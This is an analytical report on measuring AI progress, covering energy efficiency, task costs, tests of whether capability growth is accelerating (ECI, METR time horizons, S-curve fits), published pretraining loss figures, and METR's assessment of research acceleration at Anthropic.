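Energy measurements don't include profit margins, as prices do. *The Price of Progress* cites *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) for a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for hardware. That is about 1.8× a year, but *The Price of Progress* presents it as similar to its own rate of threefold a year.

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured how much energy chips used to run 86 open models on seven benchmarks. Among setups that scored at least 80% on AIME, the energy used per correct answer ranged from 1.5 watt-hours for gpt-oss-120b to 50 watt-hours for GLM-4.7. Some of that 33-fold range comes from differences in hardware. Storing an existing model's parameters at lower numerical precision cut energy use by about a quarter with almost no change in scores.

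Yang and Armour found no detectable trend in energy per benchmark point between July 2024 and August 2026. When a developer replaced a model with a newer one of the same size, the median change was a 3% reduction. Yet the best result on each of three hardware platforms was 5 to 32 times better than the oldest models' results there. Yang and Armour advise caution because few of their models date from before mid-2025. Still, the pattern matches the price data, where the best result improves quickly and the typical model hardly improves.

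### When cheaper tokens mean larger bills

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls to a fifth and a model writes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. In Yang and Armour's tests, switching on a model's reasoning mode multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the overall score by a median of 4.5 points. In eight of 44 comparisons the score fell, often because the model reached its token limit before it finished answering.

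Frontier models have become more expensive to run because higher token use and larger models have outweighed falling prices. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose 3× to 18× a year. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast with cost held constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

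*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes using models to turn mathematics from a book into proofs that the program Lean can check. Two units of material cost $4.24 with the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with an estimated $26.68 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But one 13-hour run in the same project cost about $1,300, and a month at that rate would cost about $70,000.

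## Tests of whether the growth rate is steady

Extending a doubling time into the future assumes that growth will continue at a constant rate. The rate could instead change abruptly when a new method arrives, keep rising, or fall as capability approaches a ceiling, producing an S-curve. A few years of data is often not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

Steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line on a capability index if each doubling adds the same number of points, as the Rosetta Stone paper assumes. A steeper line can therefore mean faster growth in training compute, faster algorithmic progress or both.

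### Four curves through the same points

Suppose an analyst records the best score on an index every six months for three years and gets 101, 104, 110, 114, 121, 124 and 131. Four simple curves fit these invented scores about equally well. Here t is the time in years, and the typical error is the root mean square of the gaps between a curve and the scores.

| Curve | Formula | Typical error | Year 4 | Year 5 |
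|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100 + 10t | 0.9 | 140 | 150 |
| Line with a break | 101 + 8.5t, then 11.5 points a year from year 1.5 | 0.9 | 143 | 154 |
| Accelerating curve | 101 + 7.6t + 0.8t² | 0.8 | 144 | 159 |
| S-curve | 92 + 46/(1 + e^(1.5 − t)) | 1.0 | 135 | 137 |

The past scores give little reason to prefer any one of the predictions. But two years after the last score, the highest and lowest predictions are 22 points apart, more than the straight line rises in two years.

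Analysts usually start with the residuals, the gaps between each point and the curve. If a straight line leaves positive residuals at both ends and negative ones in the middle, the trend probably bends upwards. Small residuals are not enough, though, because a curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit the past better. Information criteria add a penalty for this. For n points, k adjustable numbers and a sum of squared residuals RSS, the two most common are, up to a constant:

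AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

One direct test is to fit each curve to the early data and see how well it predicts the later data. In an invented example with four curves, after one more year the S-curve would differ from the other three by at least five points, but those three would still be within about four points of each other. Bootstrapping shows how much the choice of curve depends on a few data points.

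### A break in the ECI trend

Epoch AI used several of these tools on the 17 models that set a new high ECI score between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for a single bend in the trend line, and the best fit put the bend on 8 April 2024. The best score rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, an acceleration of about 85% that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

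Adding the bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The AIC gap corresponds to odds of e^(5.2/2), or about 13 to 1, in favour of the bend. Those odds are somewhat too high, because searching over 5,000 dates gives more chances to fit noise than the penalty for one extra parameter accounts for. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% intervals ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Epoch AI did not compare the bend with a smoothly accelerating curve.

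OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, just after that interval ends. In a newer analysis, with scores up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to ten record-setting models without reasoning training and another to 13 with it. The second line rises by 14 points a year instead of 6, and it starts 4.7 points above the first, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. A trend line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to fit such a step. If extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, so we should expect a bend around April even if nothing changed until reasoning models arrived.

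Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It applied them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index made from WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

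On the first three measures, two separate lines did best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a single growth rate. The analysts also already knew when reasoning models had arrived when they chose where to split the data, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known.

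WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Its tasks give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused on this setting in recent training. But only about a year of WeirdML results predate reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a modest change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The speed-up on such tasks is well supported but may not extend to work that is harder to check. According to the commentator Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), a further speed-up in 2026 shows clearly only when the data include Anthropic's internal models.

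### METR's time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

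ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. The constant a reflects the model's ability, and b determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero. If a is 4 and b is 0.5, then log₂ t = 8 and the horizon is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The 80% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side ln 4, or about 1.39, which is about 37 minutes here.

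The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work without help. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

METR's first results, from March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR later revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the recent doubling times got shorter.

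| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The change in the last row is equivalent to going from about 10-fold to 17-fold growth a year. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, steepening the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 109-day and 89-day figures therefore differ largely because the tasks changed, and neither should be extrapolated as if it were exact.

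The longest horizons are the least certain. The revised suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only five have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

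In a November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them 2.3-fold in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

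METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026, with many longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The doubling time may therefore describe progress on checkable tasks much better than progress in choosing what to research.

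### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's original horizons for 15 frontier models, the newest from 19 November 2025. The curve reaches its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The setup of that comparison favours the S-curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate their fit. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that they tested the curve on the same data they used to fit it.

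Later models have not followed this curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates from around June 2025 were close to 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the fit, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, although its 95% interval started at 110 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours on the revised tasks, with an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The revised tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it only near the bottom of that interval.

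Ge and colleagues also make a broader argument that is harder to dismiss. They model capability as the product of a base model's ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. In this model, continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs, which the past trend can't guarantee. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning did so on 6 June 2026. Any slowdown would therefore have become visible only in the second half of 2026, by which time METR no longer trusted its older tasks to measure the longest horizons.

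METR sees no sign of slowing in its data, which is one reason it prefers an exponential. It also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and present their work as showing how fragile the forecasts are.

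### How past extrapolations fared

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a benchmark score. One such measure is the Elo rating, which is calculated from users' votes between pairs of answers. The other is PC-1, a single number that captures most of the variation in models' results across benchmarks.

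The researchers divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These were the typical errors for frontier models, where 0.1 is ten percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
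| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

When forecasts used an intermediate measure, release date was a better predictor than training compute, probably because it also reflects improvements in methods. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts two years ahead. Assumptions about how people use a model can also matter more than the choice of forecasting method. The researchers forecast that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup and 87% with the best available one. This 33-point gap is more than three times the typical error of their forecasting method.

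Time horizons have already grown faster than one forecast predicted. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes predictions from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecast was 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time would have produced a 12-hour horizon in August, and even an 89-day doubling time would have taken until March.

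One model is still weak evidence that growth had sped up again. The seven-month trend predicted a horizon of about 6.3 hours for February, which is inside the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon at an 80% success rate also rose only 1.4-fold, from 49 to 70 minutes, compared with 2.4-fold at a 50% success rate.

Epoch AI fitted the ECI trend for reasoning models to scores available on 1 September 2026, and the line gives values between 165 and 166 for that month. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166. This is a weak test because the 90% prediction interval was about nine points wide and many other curves would also fit the result, but the older trend would have predicted only about 145. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations have greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI can complete outside benchmarks.

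### Whether acceleration depends on the scale

These tests assume that equal distances on a scale represent equal gains in capability, but critics say nothing guarantees this. Benchmark results show fairly well which of two models is better, but the size of the gap between them depends on the curve analysts use to convert scores into points. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep the models in the same order but turn a straight trend into an accelerating one.

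Time horizons are measured in a familiar unit, but the apparent size of a gain still depends on whether we count hours or doublings. Going from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 added about seven hours, more than all previous progress combined. The same step was only 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. We can't determine from the data which measure better represents the gain in capability.

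METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and tested it on tasks they had left out of the fit. The flexible curve predicted success better on all 12 of their measures. It is nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so increasing the time horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 required much less improvement than increasing it tenfold again to five hours.

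Critics also doubt that the ECI, the mathematics index and time horizons independently confirm an acceleration in 2024. The mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks. As reasoning models arrived, researchers were adding tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. METR's suite combines a collection of very short tasks with collections of mostly longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up when models moved on to them. WeirdML's straight line is consistent with these doubts, since that index comes from a single benchmark, but it is also consistent with Epoch AI's explanation that developers trained models for other kinds of task.

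Nguyen and Fithian's analysis partly addresses this. They estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities followed almost the same path as METR's published horizons, so the shape of METR's trend does not depend on that conversion. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their ability scale still depends on METR's choice of tasks, however, so it can't show whether those tasks exaggerate recent progress.

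A trend that correctly predicts next year's ECI score is useful even if the index has no natural unit. The objection matters much more when a forecaster treats a steeper ECI line as proof that research has sped up by the same factor, or chooses a score or horizon to represent an AI that can automate research.

Those thresholds often lie well beyond the measured range. METR (2026) warned in January that different reasonable choices of long tasks could produce quite different trends. Its own tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months involve working with other people. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. If difficulty rises more slowly, horizons could increase sharply with little improvement in the models, and if it rises faster, the trend could flatten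 while the models keep improving.

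## Training loss figures from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

A model's loss on a fixed text avoids some problems of benchmark indices, because nobody has to choose which tasks to include and the unit stays the same as models improve. Frontier developers rarely publish this loss, but three did so in late 2026. OpenAI published first because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development based partly on this measure.

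### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models that have finished pre-training but have had no post-training) since GPT-3.5. The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company kept out of the training data.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newer OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. All these numbers are low because code is more predictable than prose.

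Pachocki links each level of loss to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models with losses below 0.8 brought what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more of these at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels.

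Some experimental evidence supports treating loss as a measure of ability. Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University found that transformers with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. But all the models used the same body of text, tokenizer and design, whereas OpenAI has changed its data and methods many times since GPT-3.5.

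In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi (2026) accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows cause and effect. Nearly everything about OpenAI's models improved over these years, so almost any measure of progress would have correlated with mathematical ability. The prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 is also hard to test, because it doesn't specify an ability.

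### The steep fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with around three years at the old one. The steep part of the line covers only about nine months, which is a short record to extrapolate from.

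Zvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss.

That seems right about what made the released models better, but pre-training methods may still have improved. A developer with better methods can either lower the loss or reach the same loss with less compute and sell a cheaper model. If OpenAI mostly did the second until 2025, its loss curve would have stayed flat no matter how quickly training became more efficient. A return to larger training runs could then have changed the curve's slope without any change in the pace of algorithmic progress.

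In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Pachocki says the newest models include meaningful design contributions from AI. The footnote does not divide the credit between research and compute, which would be necessary to measure algorithmic progress.

### From loss to effective compute

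A fall in loss has no fixed value in compute. The conversion uses the same kind of curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small models:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, or floor, and C is now effective compute. Subtracting E from both sides and comparing two models removes the constant A:

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/α)

Suppose α is 0.1, so the exponent 1/α is 10. If the floor is 0.3, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was 0.61 above it and the later model's loss of 0.76 was 0.46 above it. The ratio of these gaps is 1.33, and raising it to the tenth power gives about 17, so the later model had about 17 times as much effective compute as GPT-4. If the floor is 0.6, the gaps are 0.31 and 0.16, their ratio is 1.94, and the later model had about 745 times as much.

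| Fall in loss | Floor of 0 | Floor of 0.3 | Floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 2.3× | 3.4× | 9.9× |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 6.1× | 17× | 745× |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 2.6× | 5.2× | 315× |

These multipliers are illustrative. The exponent is an assumption, though it is close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small modern transformers on web text. Pachocki says OpenAI does not know the loss floor for its code. The floor must be below the lowest loss any model has reached, but that rules out very few of the possible values.

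The bottom row shows the step to the middle of Pachocki's range. This step is less than half as large as the one above it, but it still takes hundreds of times more effective compute if the floor is high. Pachocki likewise writes that near the floor, progress in perplexity will appear to slow while small gains correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

The result is just as sensitive to the exponent, α. With α at 0.063, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to an 88-fold increase in effective compute at the lower floor and about a 36,000-fold increase at the higher one. Rounding also affects the result. With a floor of 0.6 and α at 0.1, losses that round to 0.91 and 0.76 are consistent with increases from about 470-fold to 1,200-fold.

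Effective compute includes the extra computing OpenAI paid for, so even a precise figure for its growth would not measure efficiency gains alone. Suppose the company's training compute had grown for three years at fivefold a year, the pace that Epoch AI measured for frontier models. That would be a 125-fold increase. A 745-fold gain in effective compute would then include a sixfold improvement from better methods, or about 1.8-fold a year. A 17-fold gain would imply that OpenAI's methods had become seven times worse. If compute had grown only fivefold in total, the same two gains would imply that methods had improved 149-fold or 3.4-fold. Crediting any of the gain to algorithms therefore requires knowing the compute behind each model, and OpenAI's essay gives only the losses.

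### Loss under steady doubling

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) works out how loss should fall if efficiency doubles at a regular pace. Its definition of efficiency is broader than algorithmic progress and covers everything that turns energy into useful training computation, including chips, number formats, model design and software. The paper assumes that a developer uses the same physical resources every year, and it adds up all the computation those resources provide.

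If efficiency doubles d times a year, the excess loss (the part above the floor) after t years is this fraction of what it was at the start:

X = (1 + (2^(dt) − 1)/(d × ln 2))^(−κ)

The expression in brackets is the growth in accumulated compute, and κ plays the same role as α above. Lu sets κ to 0.063. The table shows the formula's results for several doubling times.

| Efficiency doubles every | Excess loss left after 3 years | After 5 years |
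|---|---|---|
| Never | 92% | 89% |
| 24 months | 89% | 85% |
| 16 months | 88% | 82% |
| 8 months | 82% | 72% |
| 4 months | 71% | 54% |

The differences between rows look modest because the exponent is small. Halving the doubling time from eight months to four raises annual efficiency growth from 2.8-fold to eightfold, but after three years this removes only another 11 percentage points of the excess loss.

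Lu's calculation is theoretical and was not tested on new data. Adding up compute over the years also makes slow efficiency growth look better than it is. A developer whose efficiency never improves still accumulates compute every year, even though each annual training run is the same size as the last. This matters less after a few years of efficiency doublings, because the latest year then accounts for most of the total.

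After that, if effective compute doubles at regular intervals, the excess loss falls by a constant percentage each year. With a doubling every eight months and Lu's exponent, that percentage is about 6%. As the excess shrinks, the yearly fall in loss shrinks too, so the curve flattens. OpenAI's curve got steeper instead. If the measurements are sound and the formula holds, effective compute in OpenAI's base models must have started growing faster in 2026, through larger training runs, better methods or both.

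The formula also gives a rough estimate of the speedup. At any moment, the logarithm of effective compute grows at a yearly rate equal to the yearly fall in loss divided by α(L − E). With α at 0.1 and a floor of 0.3, effective compute doubles every 23 months on METR's slower slope at a loss of 0.9, and every 2.7 months on its faster slope at a loss of 0.8. With a floor of 0.6, the doubling time falls from 11 months to about one month.

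One doubling a month would be a more than 2,000-fold gain in a year. That is hard to believe, so either the floor is well below 0.6, the exponent is larger than 0.1, or part of the fall in loss came from something other than effective compute, such as training data that more closely resembles OpenAI's code.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, alongside a discussion of the measure's advantages and disadvantages by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the early work on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. However, loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

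Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures:

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. If α is 0.1 and the loss floor is between 0.3 and 0.6, the difference in loss corresponds to 3% to 7% more effective compute. Ho and Berg compared benchmark scores and estimated that reasoning training was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3.

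Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

These comparisons show that large gains in capability can occur without showing up in loss, but a change in loss may still be informative. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. Pachocki also accepts that reasoning drastically raises capabilities without reducing perplexity, so scientists at the two companies agree on this point.

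### How much compute Claude models used

Anthropic also released some of the missing information about compute. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of its 2026 Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, some of them far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish credits much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

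A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is low compared with the long-run trend. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and six years of growth at fivefold a year would lead to about 5 × 10²⁷, roughly 50 times the limit. The limit applies only to "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more. Still, if a frontier model was trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, its methods and data must have contributed more than outsiders would have thought if they assumed a larger figure. Studies that overestimated Claude's compute will have understated Anthropic's efficiency.

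This is evidence of fast algorithmic progress at one company, but it isn't enough to calculate a rate. That would require the compute and the losses or scores of at least two models from different dates. Anthropic's disclosure gives only an upper limit that covers most of a year's releases. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledges that the company can't see their data. Anthropic's figures may therefore not be typical of the industry.

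### Comparing companies with different tokens

Readers can compare the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Microsoft's figure can be compared directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and MAI-2 uses the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, announced that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on that test set. In the statement, which Zvi quotes, Suleyman puts the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

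A different tokeniser changes the loss even if the model predicts the text equally well. Loss is an average per token, and a tokeniser that makes longer tokens spreads the same total error over fewer of them. If a new tokeniser splits a file into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.86 becomes about 0.905 (0.86/0.95).

Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte instead, which divides the total error by the length of the original file:

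bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens)/(ln 2 × number of bytes)

If a token of code averaged four bytes, Microsoft's loss of 0.819 would be about 0.30 bits per byte. Converting to bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenisers but not for the choice of test text, so other companies would also need a data set they could all use. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data set is a special case, as Suleyman says.

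Changing tokenisers can also distort a single company's trend. OpenAI adopted a new tokeniser with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for the change. If they don't, and the new tokens are longer, the curve understates the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. In the invented example, a real improvement from 0.91 to 0.86 would have been almost invisible. The curve would then look too flat from 2023 to 2025, and its bend in 2026 would look too sharp. The fall during 2026 would be unaffected as long as OpenAI used the same tokeniser throughout the year.

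### Whether the bend is real

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but does not rule it out, noting that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small. A small test set makes each model's loss a less reliable estimate of its performance on code in general. It affects comparisons between models less, because they all predict the same tokens and an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss. A large fall over several successive models is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone.

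A systematic error is more plausible, and its most likely source is the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that the relationship between a model's loss on one collection of text and its loss on others depends mainly on the pre-training data, and much less on model size, tokeniser and training settings. A company that adds more code to its training data can therefore reduce its loss on code by more than its loss on other text. If OpenAI did this for its 2026 models, by which time coding agents had become a major product, the curve would overstate the models' general improvement.

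Pachocki accepts a version of this argument for older models, writing in the essay's footnotes that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and that general text would suit the comparison better. Plotting the same models' loss on ordinary prose would show whether the bend is specific to code.

According to IT之家, Kaplan considers loss easy to manipulate and warns that companies could game it once they are judged by it. Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. A developer could choose data that resembles the test set, or pre-train a weaker model and rely more on reinforcement learning.

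OpenAI had little reason to manipulate the figures it published in November, since they came from a test set it used for its own research. Unintended overfitting is harder to rule out, because OpenAI's researchers judge pre-training progress by the loss on this set and so will tend to keep methods that lower it. With a small test set, some of those methods may help more on its code than on anything else.

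## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

Losses and benchmark scores measure how good a company's models are, but finding out what made them improve requires the company's records. In 2026 Anthropic opened some of its records to outside investigators, while OpenAI and Google published data on how often their models complete the tasks staff give them.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The project used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

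The investigators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and past data on pre-training and reinforcement learning efficiency. According to the list Zvi quotes, they also saw staffing figures, code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They interviewed about 15 employees on a broad range of agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic held back a few items, and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

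METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing material, including estimates of acceleration in training, forecasts for future models, and the split of progress between compute, data and algorithms.

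METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. But the full evidence would not have settled everything. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

### About twice the earlier rate

The main measurement left in the public version uses the AECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

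| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5× |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7× |
| METR, AECI with newer unreleased models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| METR, AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR staff, overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise them) |

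The 95% interval applies to one way of analysing the scores. Other ways of analysing them widen the range, mostly at the low end, where a value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls three of these by their codenames, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October. Zvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the evidence because they can't test the unreleased models.

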